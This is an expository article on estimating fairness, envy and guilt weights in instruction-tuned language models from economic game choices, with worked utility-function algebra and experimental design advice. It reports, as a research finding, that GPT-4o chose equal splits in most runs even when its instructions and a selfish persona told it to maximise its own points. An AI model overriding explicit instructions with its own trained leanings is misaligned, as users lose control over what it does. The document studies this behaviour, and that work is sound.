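# Structural estimation of fairness and self-interest parameters in instruction-tuned language models

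## The question and the concepts it needs

Structural estimation means writing down a model of how someone makes choices, then finding the parameter values that best fit the choices they made. Economists use it to study fairness. They ask people to divide money, assume that each person weighs their own payoff against the other person's, and estimate the weights from the divisions. Researchers now do the same with instruction-tuned language models, the systems behind chat assistants. In many of these games, the models divide money more evenly than people do.

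In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, divide 100 points with another participant, either 50 each or 90 for itself and 10 for its partner. GPT-4o chose the equal split in 88% of runs, although its instructions told it to choose what would maximise its own points. Human subjects facing the same payoffs chose the equal split 18% of the time. The researchers then rewrote the system prompt, the text that precedes the user's request, to describe the model as purely self-interested. GPT-4o then chose the equal split in 90% of runs, a difference of about one run, since each condition had 50 runs.

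What number could summarise this behaviour, and would that number explain it? These questions are easy to confuse because a large "fairness weight" sounds like a reason for acting fairly.

Some models do give less when prompted to be selfish, and any account of the models that stay fair has to allow for this. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to share 100 dollars. It gave away 46.4% on average by default and 22.1% under a selfish prompt. The older GPT-3.5 gave only about 5% under the selfish prompts in Phelps and Russell's *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2023).

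### Four games

In the dictator game, one player divides a fixed sum and the other receives the rest. A purely self-interested dictator gives nothing. The recipient cannot retaliate, so Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, treat any gift as non-strategic. They cite a meta-analysis in which people give away about 28% on average. Most of the eight models they tested centred on an even split, though one small Qwen model fairly often kept more for itself.

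The ultimatum game adds a veto by letting a responder accept or reject the division a proposer offers. In one version that Lu and colleagues use, the proposer picks either 50 points each or 80 for itself and 20 for the responder. If the responder rejects the unequal offer, both get 10. The veto makes a generous offer ambiguous, since a selfish proposer who fears rejection will also make one.

In the trust game, the first mover can either stop, which gives each player 30 points, or invest. If the first mover invests, the second mover chooses between 50 points each and 90 for itself with 10 for the investor. GPT-4o faced this second decision in the case above. That decision is effectively a dictator game with two options, except that the investor has just taken a risk, so the second mover may also want to repay that trust.

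In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, the first player chooses to cooperate or defect, and the second player sees that choice before making their own. With typical payoffs, the players get 65 each if both cooperate and 25 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 10. The second player therefore earns more by defecting, whatever the first player does.

### From choices to weights

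Estimating the weights from choices relies on revealed preference, the idea that what someone picks from the available options is evidence of how they rank them. A utility function represents this ranking by giving each allocation a score. In the fairness literature, the score is the player's own payoff plus or minus a term that depends on the other player's payoff, and the weights determine the size of that term.

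Choices can fail to fit any such function. For example, someone might choose allocation A when B is available, then in another round choose B when A would leave part of the budget unspent. No stable ranking produces both choices. The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out such contradictions, including those that run through a chain of choices. Afriat proved in 1967 that choices from a set of budgets satisfy the axiom exactly when some utility function accounts for them.

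Language models do well on this test in simple division tasks. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, had four models divide 100 points between themselves and a partner over 25 rounds, at exchange rates that changed from round to round. They scored the answers on an index that equals 1 when no choice contradicts another. The models averaged between 0.968 and 0.999, against averages of 0.860 to 0.967 in comparable human experiments. The results were weaker for moral questions. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, had 39 models give constrained answers to five ethical questions over 161 rounds, and only seven were more consistent than 95% of data sets with randomised answers.

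A high score, however, does not show that a model weighs payoffs, because a fixed habit can also produce one. A model that hands over 50 of the 100 points in every round, whatever the exchange rate, is perfectly consistent, since that division always maximizes a standard utility function (the product of the two payoffs). A high score shows only that it is reasonable to try fitting a utility function to the choices.

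The simplest utility function that can describe the GPT-4o case has one weight, the guilt weight β, which is the utility lost for each unit by which one's own payoff exceeds the other player's. The equal split has a utility of 50 because neither player is ahead. Keeping 90 and leaving 10 puts the model 80 units ahead, so its utility is 90 − 80β. The two options have equal utility at β = 0.5, and the equal split has the higher utility when β is above 0.5.

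Taken literally, this predicts the same choice every time, and GPT-4o did not make the same choice every time. Estimation therefore also needs a rule for noisy choice, nearly always the logit rule. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(utility/λ), or written out for option i:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/λ)

where the sum runs over all the options on offer. The noise scale λ governs how loosely choices follow utility. As λ shrinks towards zero the best option wins every time, and as it grows the choice approaches a blind draw. The formula has a derivation behind it, which Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, use for their own estimates: add to each option's utility a random disturbance scaled by λ, let the chooser take the option with the highest total, and, if the disturbances follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel), the choice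 probabilities come out in just this form.

With β = 0.6 and λ = 4, values picked here for easy arithmetic, the equal split scores 50 and keeping 90 scores 90 − 48 = 42. Dividing the difference of 8 by λ gives 2, and exp(2) is about 7.4, so the odds are about 7.4 to 1 in favour of the equal split. That is a probability of 0.88, which matches GPT-4o's rate under the ordinary instructions.

A purely self-interested chooser has β = 0 and, at the same noise scale, would take the equal split about once in 22,000 runs. The 90% observed under the selfish instruction corresponds to a β of about 0.61. On this reading, the instruction was meant to set the weight to zero but left it unchanged. However, one frequency is not enough to estimate both β and λ, because β = 0.7 with λ = 8 also yields 0.88. Estimating both requires many menus with different payoffs.

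### Training and prompting

A language model starts as a base model, a network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Instruction tuning trains it further, so that it answers requests instead of continuing them. Safety tuning is the part of this later training meant to make the assistant harmless and well-behaved. One common method for both is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training makes the answers they favour more likely.

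All of this changes the network's internal parameters, but a persona prompt does not. It is text that tells the model to adopt a character or a set of priorities ("you care only about your own payoff"), and its influence ends with the conversation. Some models follow such text closely. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) found that a self-interested persona led models to pick the selfish allocation in two-option dictator games.

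The distinction suggests an explanation for GPT-4o's behaviour. Safety tuning may have left a leaning towards fairness in the parameters that is too strong for a sentence of instruction to override. Cook and colleagues raise a similar possibility, warning that training for helpfulness and inoffensiveness may tilt models towards socially desirable answers. They also point out that other tendencies come from the original training text, without any designer intending them. Einwiller and colleagues list several possible sources and call them hard to isolate.

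Lu and colleagues also ran o3-mini and o4-mini, two OpenAI models built for step-by-step reasoning. At the payoffs of the opening case, and with no instruction to be selfish, neither model chose the equal split in any run. Whatever effect OpenAI's later training had on GPT-4o, it did not make all of the company's assistants fair.

### What a weight means when no money changes hands

Experimenters pay laboratory subjects, which justifies economists in assuming that the payoffs matter to them. A language model receives no payment. In Lu and colleagues' prompts, each point stood for 50 cents, though nobody actually paid this money, and raising the value of a point to 50 or even 5,000 dollars left GPT-4o's pattern of choices essentially the same. Of twelve published studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, four described a hypothetical payment scheme in the prompt, six did not, and two did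 so only for some tasks.

So a β of 0.6 for GPT-4o means that the model's answers occur about as often as they would if they came from a chooser who lost 0.6 of a point for every point of advantage. This is an as-if summary of choices, and it doesn't show that the model minds being ahead or that any process inside the network compares the two payoffs. Lu and colleagues interpret their own estimates this way, calling them "pseudo-true values", which are the values that fit best within the assumed model, whether or not that model is right. Seror likewise describes his method as "agnostic to the source of this coherence".

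A fitted weight summarizes how a model behaves under a particular prompt. Mistral Small 3.2, one of the models that Cook and colleagues tested, offered around 6% of the pot when asked to advise the dictator and around 51% when assigned the dictator's role in the same game.

Different processes can produce an 88% rate in a single menu, and hence the same weight β. GPT-4o might weigh the payoffs against each other, or it might follow a rule of splitting evenly. Lu and colleagues lean towards the rule, because the model's choices hardly changed when the payoffs did. A model might also recognise the game and reproduce material from its training data. When Cook and colleagues asked Phi 4, a Microsoft model, to justify its offer in a dictator game, its answer referred to game theory and to offers that people commonly accept. Acceptance is irrelevant in that game, because a refusal does not reduce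 the dictator's payoff.

It is circular to say that GPT-4o splits evenly because its guilt weight is high if the even splits are the only evidence for the high weight. A causal interpretation of the weight gains some support when the weight predicts choices that were not used to fit it, and more support when changing the supposed cause also changes the behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment of the second kind on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that represents a network's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared the activity under two prompts that differed in one word, "generous" or "selfish", and selected the 2,048 features that differed most. Then they kept the generous prompt and replaced the values of some of these features with their values under the selfish one. Replacing 328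 features that are also active in multistep reasoning tasks cut average giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for 328 features drawn at random from those they had not linked to any type of task.

The researchers also used the dictator game to build a single adjustment to the network's activity, which they then applied in the trust game. The adjustment raised the average investment from 16.4% of the endowment to 43.2%, and reversing it lowered the average to 2.8%. It barely affected the answers to three reasoning puzzles with no social content. These results are evidence about what produces giving in one small model, and getting them required no utility function. Fitting a utility function to the same model's gifts would not have shown which features to change.

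A fitted weight can be used to describe a model's choices or to explain them, and the two uses need different evidence. As a description, the weight summarizes many choices in one number, which researchers can use to compare models with each other or with people. The description is good if it predicts new choices accurately. The explanatory claim is that safety tuning left some models with a high fairness weight, and that this weight is why they keep acting fairly when told to be selfish or competitive. To support this claim, a researcher must show that tuning raised the weight, that the weight stays high under those instructions, and that the weight, rather than a fixed rule or a memorized textbook answer, accounts for the choices.

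Both uses begin with the same work. The researcher chooses a utility function, which determines the motives that the weights can represent, and designs payoffs under which different weights lead to different choices. The researcher then presents those choices to the language model many times, in varied wording, and fits the weights together with the noise scale. Comparing the weights across personas, or before and after fine-tuning, makes sense only after the fitted model has predicted choices held back from the fitting.

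## Choosing a utility function

A guilt weight alone can describe only a player who comes out ahead. The function behind most later estimates also covers a player who falls behind. It dates from 1999, when Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed it to explain why people share money evenly in some experiments and act selfishly in others. If a player receives x and the other player receives y, the player's utility is

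u = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

At most one of the two penalties applies to any allocation. The envy weight α is the utility lost per unit by which the other player is ahead, and β is the guilt weight, as before.

The two weights determine how much money a player would give up to narrow the payoff gap. A player who is ahead with β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player, because the transfer costs one dollar and narrows the gap by two. At β = 1, the player would be willing to throw a dollar away to reduce the lead. Fehr and Schmidt find this implausible, so they require β to stay below 1. They set no upper limit on α, the envy weight. A player who is behind with α = 4 would give up a dollar to cut the other player's payoff by 1.25 dollars.

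They also assume that β is never negative and never larger than α. They believe some people enjoy being ahead, which would make β negative, but leave them out because such people have almost no effect on the outcomes of the experiments in question. This reason does not apply to a language model prompted to compete.

### Two notations for one function

In 2002 Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, wrote utility as a weighted average of the two payoffs, with a weight on the other player's payoff that depends on who is ahead. Without their extra terms for reciprocity, the function is

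u = (1 − ρ)x + ρy when x ≥ y

u = (1 − σ)x + σy when x ≤ y

With two players, this is the Fehr-Schmidt function in another notation. For a player who is ahead, x − β(x − y) rearranges to (1 − β)x + βy, so ρ = β. For a player who is behind, x − α(y − x) rearranges to (1 + α)x − αy, so σ = −α.

In one of the choices that Horton and colleagues took from Charness and Rabin, the dictator picks either 600 for itself and 400 for the other player, or 300 for itself and 700 for the other. In the Charness-Rabin notation, the first option scores 600 − 200ρ and the second 300 + 400σ. In the Fehr-Schmidt notation, the scores are 600 − 200β and 300 − 400α, which are equal to the first pair because β = ρ and α = −σ.

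The signs of the weights define the usual types of player:

| Type | α | β | σ (behind) | ρ (ahead) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inequality-averse | positive | positive | negative | positive |
| Welfare-minded | negative | positive | positive | positive |
| Competitive | positive | negative | negative | negative |
| Inequality-seeking | negative | negative | positive | negative |

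A welfare-minded player places some positive weight on both payoffs, whoever is ahead. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) points out the special case ρ = σ = ½, in which only the total matters. Such a player would be indifferent in the example above because both options add up to 1,000. A competitive player wants the other player to have less in every allocation and will give up some of its own payoff to achieve this.

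A player with a negative envy weight will give something up to help a person who is already better off. Charness and Rabin found that their subjects cared more about raising everyone's payoffs, especially the lowest ones, than about closing gaps. This suggests that a player may help a richer partner because doing so raises the total payoff. The utility function could include a separate weight for that motive.

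### Why two-person choices cannot separate efficiency from envy and guilt

Adding an efficiency weight γ on the total payoff gives

u = x + γ(x + y) − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

The formula now has three social motives, but choices between two-person allocations cannot determine all three weights. Collecting terms for a player who is ahead gives

u = (1 + γ − β)x + (γ + β)y

and for a player who is behind

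u = (1 + γ + α)x + (γ − α)y

In both cases the two coefficients add up to 1 + 2γ. Dividing by that sum turns the expression back into the Charness-Rabin form, with

ρ = (γ + β) / (1 + 2γ)

σ = (γ − α) / (1 + 2γ)

Dividing utility by 1 + 2γ changes nothing that a researcher can observe. The ranking of the options stays the same, and so do the logit probabilities if the noise scale λ is divided by the same factor, because they depend only on the ratio u/λ. Since λ is unknown, it absorbs the factor 1 + 2γ. The choices therefore determine only three numbers (ρ, σ and a rescaled λ), while the model has four unknowns, and more data of the same kind cannot solve this problem. It arises because the total payoff equals 2x plus the other player's lead minus one's own lead, so the efficiency term is a linear combination of terms already in the function.

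If γ = 0.2, α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the common factor is 1.4, so ρ = 0.7/1.4 = 0.5 and σ = 0.1/1.4 ≈ 0.07. A player with no efficiency weight (γ = 0), α ≈ −0.07 and β = 0.5 has the same ρ and σ, so makes the same choices.

Suppose both players choose between 40 each and a split that gives them 36 and their partner 100. The player with the efficiency weight scores the options at 56 and 56.8, and the player without it scores them at 40 and about 40.57. The gap between the options is 1.4 times as large for the first player. If that player's noise scale is also 1.4 times as large (5.6 compared with 4), both players take the second option 53.6% of the time. Yet the first player mildly resents being behind but values the larger total, while the second is mildly pleased to see the partner ahead.

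These are two points on a line of solutions. Every γ from zero upwards fits the same choices if β is 0.5 and α is about −0.07 + 0.86γ. At γ = 1, for example, the envy weight α is 0.79. A researcher could therefore report almost any degree of envy from one set of answers by changing the assumed value of γ.

Most studies avoid the problem by leaving out γ, which is equivalent to setting it to zero. This is harmless for predicting further two-person choices, but it can mislead researchers about what changed in a model. For example, if fine-tuning raises γ from 0 to 0.2 and leaves α at 0.1 and β at 0.5, a researcher who fits the function without γ will estimate that β is unchanged and that α has fallen to −0.07. The researcher may then conclude that the training removed envy.

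### What breaks the tie

Adding a third person can separate the weights if the researcher combines choices from groups of different sizes and assumes that the weights, and the way penalties are averaged, stay the same across them. Fehr and Schmidt extend their function to larger groups by averaging the envy and guilt penalties over the other players. When either player in the example is ahead of a single partner, they will give up at most one point to raise the partner by one point. When they are ahead of two people, the player with the efficiency weight will give up at most 0.64 points to raise one of them by a point, and the player without it at most 0.5. Three-person choices alone can't separate the weights, because the same algebra applies with 1 + 3γ in place of 1 + 2γ.

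Another approach is to remove the chooser's own payoff from the decision. A disinterested allocator divides money between two other people and receives the same amount whatever happens. Giving them 40 each, rather than 30 and 60, lowers the total payoff by 10 to achieve equality, and self-interest cannot explain that choice. However, Fehr and Schmidt's players care only about gaps that involve themselves. If both recipients are poorer than the allocator, their utility function ranks allocations by the recipients' total and predicts 30 and 60. To explain the even split, the researcher must add a weight on gaps between other people, and this weight need not equal α or β.

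Curvature also makes it possible to estimate the parameters separately, because one term is a combination of the others only when payoffs and payoff gaps enter the utility function linearly. If the guilt penalty grows with the square of the lead, for instance, no combination of the other terms reproduces it. The separate estimates are then only as reliable as the assumed curve.

Finally, the researcher can assume that the envy and guilt parameters are equal. The choices in the example then have exactly one solution, γ = 0.67 with α = β = 0.5. Other weights also fit the same choices, so this solution depends on the assumption.

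### A normalised function, and the agents it leaves out

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, build this symmetry into a function for games that also have environmental consequences:

U = (1/B)·{θm·[(1 − θa)X + θa·Y] − θeq·|X − Y| + θenv·E}

Here X and Y are the two players' total payoffs, E is the environmental outcome, and B is a fixed unit of 10 tokens. The altruism share θa, between 0 and 1, divides the material weight θm between the two payoffs. The equality weight θeq applies to the gap between the payoffs, regardless of who is ahead, and a negative value means that the agent prefers larger gaps. The researchers require θm + |θeq| + θenv = 1. Without a constraint like this, doubling every weight and the noise scale would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so the overall size of the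 weights could not be estimated from the data.

When the options do not differ in E, the function translates into Charness and Rabin's notation as

ρ = θa + θeq/θm

σ = θa − θeq/θm

The player from the earlier example, with ρ = 0.5 and σ = 0.07, has θa = 0.29, θm = 0.82 and θeq = 0.18.

Because the absolute values of the weights sum to one, an agent that cares more about the environment must have a smaller θm or a smaller |θeq|, even if it trades its own tokens against the payoff gap exactly as before. Abels and colleagues therefore use ratios such as θeq/θm to measure how much of one thing an agent will give up for another. The normalised function can also describe an agent that cares only about fairness, which no finite ρ and σ can do. One of the personas in Horton and colleagues' experiments told the model, "You only care about fairness between players." An agent that took this literally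 would put no weight on its own payoff as such, so it would have θm = 0 and θeq = 1.

However, the restriction on θa prevents the function from representing a competitive agent. Such an agent has a negative ρ and a negative σ, but adding the two translations gives ρ + σ = 2θa, which cannot be negative. Even if θa is zero, ρ and σ either have opposite signs or are both zero, so the fit must get at least one of them wrong. The function can represent a taste for inequality, but an agent with only that taste is as happy to fall behind as to get ahead.

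The same restriction excludes most of the people Fehr and Schmidt's model describes. In their notation, ρ + σ is β − α, so the normalised function requires guilt to be at least as large as envy. Fehr and Schmidt assume that guilt is at most as large as envy, so the two functions overlap only where guilt and envy are equal.

A common numerical shortcut has a similar limitation. Fitting routines work more smoothly when a parameter can take any value, so a researcher may fit the logarithm of each weight. This forces every weight to be positive. If γ and β are both positive, ρ is too, so the fit cannot return a negative ρ.

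An agent with ρ = −0.2 can take 50 points and give its partner 40, or take 48 and give its partner 10. It scores these options at 52 and 55.6, so it usually chooses the second, giving up two points to reduce its partner's payoff by 30. With any positive ρ the first option scores higher, so under the logit rule the agent would choose the second less than half the time. If a researcher fits positive weights to this agent's answers, β will move towards zero and the noise scale will grow, making the agent look selfish and somewhat erratic. That would be a serious error in a study of whether models obey competitive instructions. A selfish agent is also difficult to fit, because its weights are zero and their logarithms are minus infinity.

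### Curved preferences

Linear utility functions predict that, apart from noise, a player dividing points in the dictator game either keeps everything or splits evenly. A player who keeps x of 100 points, with x at least 50, has a lead of 2x − 100, so the Fehr-Schmidt utility is (1 − 2β)x + 100β. This rises with x if β is below 0.5 and falls if β is above 0.5, so a deliberate gift of 28 points is impossible unless β is exactly 0.5. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that some dictators' behaviour calls for a nonlinear version.

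Andreoni and Miller, in *Giving According to GARP* (2002), used a function that allows intermediate gifts, the constant-elasticity or CES function:

u = [a·x^r + (1 − a)·y^r]^(1/r)

The share a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on one's own payoff, and r, at most 1, sets the curvature. (The original letters are α and ρ, which have other meanings here.) At r = 1 the function is a weighted sum. As r approaches zero it becomes a weighted product, and as r falls towards minus infinity only the smaller payoff counts.

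To estimate the two parameters, the experimenter varies the price of giving. In Andreoni and Miller's games, according to *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences*, a unit for the recipient cost the dictator between 0.25 and 3 units. If each unit given costs p, the best choice satisfies

x/y = [a·p / (1 − a)]^(1/(1 − r))

Suppose a = ½ and the budget is 100 points. When giving costs one for one, the player splits evenly for any r below 1. When each point given costs two, the split depends on r. At r = 0.5 the player keeps 67 points and the other receives 17, because giving has become a poor use of the budget. At r = −1 the player keeps 41 and the other receives 29, so the player spends more than half the budget to hold the payoffs close together. As r approaches zero, the share spent on giving approaches half at every price. We can therefore learn how someone trades equality against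 the total from their response to a price change, but not from an even split at equal prices. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, in *Individual Preferences for Giving* (2007), estimated the same function separately for each person from choices along many budget lines.

The CES function treats being ahead and being behind alike, apart from the share a, so it has no separate parameters for envy and guilt. It also cannot represent a competitive agent, since 1 − a is never negative. When r is negative, the function is undefined at payoffs of zero, which matters for dictators who give nothing.

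*Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) is the broadest comparison so far of utility functions with human subjects, and it bears on how much curvature matters for describing actual choices. The abstract gives the number of candidate functions as 476, but the revised analysis ranks 526. They were built by switching 17 features on and off, such as exponents, an altruism term or separate weights for envy and guilt. The data came from 73 people who repeatedly chose between two allocations, with payoffs from 1 to 5, and also predicted each other's choices. The ranking penalised functions for each additional parameter.

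The winner has seven parameters:

u = v·(x − x′)^p + w·(y − y′)^q − α·max(y − x, 0)^s − β·max(x − y, 0)^s

where x′ and y′ are the payoffs in the other option on offer. The familiar functions did much worse. CES came 255th, Charness and Rabin's function 268th and Fehr and Schmidt's 292nd. On a scale from chance to a separate best function for each person, the winner covered 95% of the distance, CES 41% and Fehr-Schmidt about a third. Of all the features, allowing exponents improved the fit most.

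The ranking should be interpreted with care. Charness and Rabin's function and Fehr and Schmidt's are the same in two-person choices, so the 24 places between them must come from how the study bounded or fitted the parameters. The study's version of CES also omits the outer exponent, 1/r, on the grounds that the noise scale absorbs it. The noise scale can absorb a constant factor but not an exponent, which stretches some differences in utility more than others and so changes the logit probabilities. Unless p and q equal 1, the top-ranked function scores an allocation differently depending on the alternative beside it, so it does not provide the single ranking of allocations that revealed preference assumes.

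The winning function also relies on curvature to separate altruism, envy and guilt. If all its exponents were 1, the three would overlap in the same way as efficiency, envy and guilt do above. Yet the exponents are the hardest part to estimate. Stanley and colleagues simulated players with known parameters, gave each 60 choices and refitted the function. The true and recovered values correlated at 0.83 for self-interest, 0.86 for altruism, 0.71 for envy and 0.60 for guilt, and at 0.39, 0.67 and 0.37 for the three exponents.

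Their estimates are evidence against fixing the signs of the parameters in advance. Guilt exceeded envy for 68% of the choosers, contrary to Fehr and Schmidt's assumption, and a third of the choosers put a negative weight on the other person's payoff. If ordinary students vary this much, there is little reason to rule out negative weights for language models under a competitive prompt.

### The Kantian weight

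Every function up to this point scores allocations. The Kantian weight κ applies to strategies, meaning complete plans for what to do in each position of a game. Alger and Weibull introduced the idea in 2013, and van Leeuwen and Alger (2023), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, combine it with envy and guilt:

u = (1 − κ)·(expected own payoff) + κ·(own payoff if the other player used the same strategy) − α·(expected amount behind) − β·(expected amount ahead)

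The expectations depend on what the player believes the other player will do, so a researcher needs data on those beliefs as well as on the choices. The second term makes sense only if either player could have either role, so the experimenters tell each subject that they are equally likely to move first or second.

In one trust game, GPT-4o usually chose 50 points each over 90 for itself and 10 for the investor. If everyone invests and returns money, everyone gets 50. If everyone invests and keeps the money, each player gets 90 half the time and 10 the other half, which also averages 50. The Kantian term is the same for both plans, so κ gives no reason to prefer the even split. A larger κ only reduces the weight on the extra 40 points GPT-4o would get by keeping the money.

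The result changes when cooperation gives each player 70 points. Returning money then has a universal payoff of 70, against 50 for keeping it. For a player with no envy or guilt who expects the other to invest, the Kantian gain is 20κ. The expected loss is 10(1 − κ), because the player gives up 20 points only when moving second, which happens half the time. Such a player returns the money if κ is above one third.

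In a dictator game with a fixed sum and random roles, the universal payoff is always half the sum, however the subject divides it. Choices in that game therefore can't be used to estimate κ, so van Leeuwen and Alger needed games in which the total depends on what the players do. They had 136 people play 18 versions of the sequential prisoner's dilemma, the trust game and the ultimatum game. Two or three types described the subjects best, each combining some Kantian concern with envy, guilt or both. Lu and colleagues fitted the same function to GPT-4o and allowed every weight to be positive or negative.

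Van Leeuwen and Alger also estimate a version with reciprocity, in which the guilt weight can change after the other player makes a kind move and the envy weight after an unkind one. In the trust game, investing counts as a kind move, so the second mover's choices reveal only the sum of guilt and reciprocity. Dictator choices with the same payoffs would help separate the two.

### Which function for which question

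The Charness-Rabin function, with ρ and σ free to take either sign, is the best starting point for testing whether a model obeys a selfish or competitive persona. The model obeys a selfish persona if both weights are close to zero, and a competitive one if both are negative. The same two parameters can be used to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. A researcher can report them as guilt and envy for readers who prefer those terms, but should not claim that training changed envy rather than concern for efficiency.

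Two-person choices with a linear utility function are not enough for a study that aims to separate concern for equality from concern for the total payoff. A CES function, estimated from choices in which the price of giving varies, measures the trade-off between the two directly, assuming that no subject is competitive. Alternatively, the study can use choices in groups of different sizes, which keeps envy and guilt in the utility function.

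The normalised function is useful when a persona concerns something besides money, or is defined only by a preference for equality. It can be used for competitive personas only if its altruism share is allowed to be negative. The Kantian function suits strategic games, but only when the researcher has also collected the model's beliefs. Extra exponents are worth trying when the goal is to predict new choices, but they need much more data, and their estimated values are less reliable than the predictions.

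A study should report the noise scale and the unit of payoff along with the weights, whichever utility function it uses. Readers can then convert the estimates into ρ and σ, where a conversion exists, and compare them with results from studies that used other functions.

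## Choosing payoffs that reveal the weights

With a linear utility function, the dictator game shows only whether β is below or above 0.5, as Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) note in *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates*. Dictators with β = 0.51 and β = 0.99 both offer half, even though, when ahead, the first would pay at most $1.04 to give the partner a dollar and the second would pay up to $99.

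A dictator's choices hardly depend on the envy weight α, which affects utility only for offers above half. There, each further unit given away lowers the dictator's utility by 1 + 2α, so a dictator makes such offers only by mistake unless α is below −0.5.

### Changing the price of giving

A researcher can learn more by changing what a gift costs. Suppose a player who is ahead can give up one unit so that the partner receives m units and is still behind. The player's own payoff falls by 1 and the lead shrinks by 1 + m, so utility changes by β(1 + m) − 1. The player gives when

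β > 1/(1 + m)

At m = 3 the threshold is 0.25, at m = 1 it is 0.5, and at m = 1/3 it is 0.75. A player who gives at m = 1 but not at m = 1/3 has a β between 0.5 and 0.75. To put a threshold at any other value t, the researcher sets m to (1 − t)/t. *Online Appendix for SOCIAL PREFERENCES*, by Fehr and Charness, reports that Andreoni and Miller varied the price this way for 176 students, who each made between 8 and 11 choices.

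At m = 0, the partner receives nothing and the player destroys a unit of their own payoff. The threshold is then 1, which is Fehr and Schmidt's upper limit on β.

These menus can't distinguish a competitive player from a selfish one, because both keep everything in every menu. Telling them apart requires a menu that lets the player give up some of their own payoff to reduce the partner's. If a player who is ahead can give up one unit to reduce the partner's payoff by d units, with d above 1, they will do so when β is below −1/(d − 1).

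By the same reasoning, a player who is behind gives up one unit to lower the partner's payoff by d units when α > 1/(d − 1), and to raise it by m units when α < −1/(1 + m). The table shows one menu of each kind, with the chooser's payoff first.

| Situation | Option A | Option B | The player prefers B when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead, burn 12 | 90, 10 | 78, 10 | β > 1 |
| Ahead, give at m = 1/3 | 90, 10 | 78, 14 | β > 0.75 |
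| Ahead, give at m = 1 | 90, 10 | 78, 22 | β > 0.5 |
| Ahead, give at m = 3 | 90, 10 | 78, 46 | β > 0.25 |
| Ahead, pay 10 to take 50 away | 90, 60 | 80, 10 | β < −0.25 |
| Behind, pay 10 to take 30 away | 40, 80 | 30, 50 | α > 0.5 |
| Behind, pay 10 to give 30 | 40, 60 | 30, 90 | α < −0.25 |

No option in the table is an equal split, so models like GPT-4o, which may follow a rule of splitting evenly, cannot apply that rule here. Since these are two-person choices, β still absorbs any concern for the total payoff.

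Different exchange rates also help to separate the weights from the noise. GPT-4o's rate of equal splits fits β = 0.6 with λ = 4 and β = 0.7 with λ = 8 equally well. Changing the exchange rate would distinguish the two pairs, since in the menu with m = 1/3 the first predicts giving 35% of the time and the second 48%. Doubling all the payoffs would not, because both pairs would still predict the same rate of equal splits.

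### Rejecting an offer

Economists often estimate envy from the ultimatum game instead. A responder who accepts a share s of the pot, with s below half, has a utility of s − α(1 − 2s). Rejection leaves both players with nothing, for a utility of zero. The responder therefore rejects when

α > s/(1 − 2s)

The threshold for α is 0.125 for an offer of 10%, 0.33 for 20%, 0.75 for 30% and 2 for 40%. Asking a responder about each possible offer places α between two neighbouring thresholds.

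This method has two weaknesses. Anyone with a zero or negative α accepts every positive offer, so accepting doesn't distinguish a selfish responder from one who likes to see the partner do well. A responder may also reject a low offer to punish the person who made it. Evidence from humans suggests that this matters. Nunnari and Pozzi's *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (2022), which extends their earlier paper to 40 articles, reports an average envy weight of 0.63 in strategic games and 0.12 in individual choices. The average guilt weight is lower in strategic games (0.11) than in individual choices (0.31). Menus in which the partner has no move, like those in the table, therefore give cleaner estimates of both weights.

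### Three published instruments

Researchers can use several sets of menus that economists and psychologists have already tested on people. Abels and colleagues include three of the best-known sets in a battery of 15 that they adapted for language models.

*The Geometry of Distributional Preferences and a Non-Parametric Identification Approach* (Kerschbamer, 2015) introduces the Equality Equivalence Test. In each question, the chooser picks between an equal split and an unequal one. Within a list of questions, only the chooser's payoff in the unequal option changes, rising from one question to the next. The researcher records where the chooser switches from the equal option to the unequal one. The unequal option puts the chooser ahead of the partner in one list and behind in another.

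Suppose, for illustration, that the equal split gives each player 50 points and the unequal option gives the partner 30. A selfish chooser switches to the unequal option once their own payoff from it passes 50, and a competitive chooser switches below 50. A chooser who switches only at 60 gives up as much as 10 points to avoid a lead of 30, which corresponds to β = 10/30, or 0.33. If the unequal option instead gives the partner 70, a chooser who switches at 55 gives up as much as 5 points to avoid trailing by 15, which corresponds to α = 5/15, also 0.33.

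Even without these conversions, the two switching points show whether the chooser is kind, neutral or hostile when ahead and when behind, which gives nine types. Kerschbamer assumes that preferences are consistent, that people want more money for themselves when the partner's payoff is fixed, and that kindness or hostility depends only on who is ahead. The last assumption excludes someone who thinks it fair to earn 20% more than the partner but unfair to earn 30% more. In *How to elicit distributional preferences*, Krawczyk and Le Lec modified the test to check this assumption and found that it generally held.

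The test has a drawback for language models because every question includes an equal split. A model that always picks the equal split never switches in either list, so it appears to have very high guilt and envy weights.

In *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018) gave 174 Swiss students a series of choices between two allocations on a budget line. The slope of the line determined how much of their own payoff students had to give up to change their partner's. Some choices followed a kind or unkind act by the partner, which let the researchers estimate reciprocity separately from α and β. They then sorted the students by their weights and found three groups.

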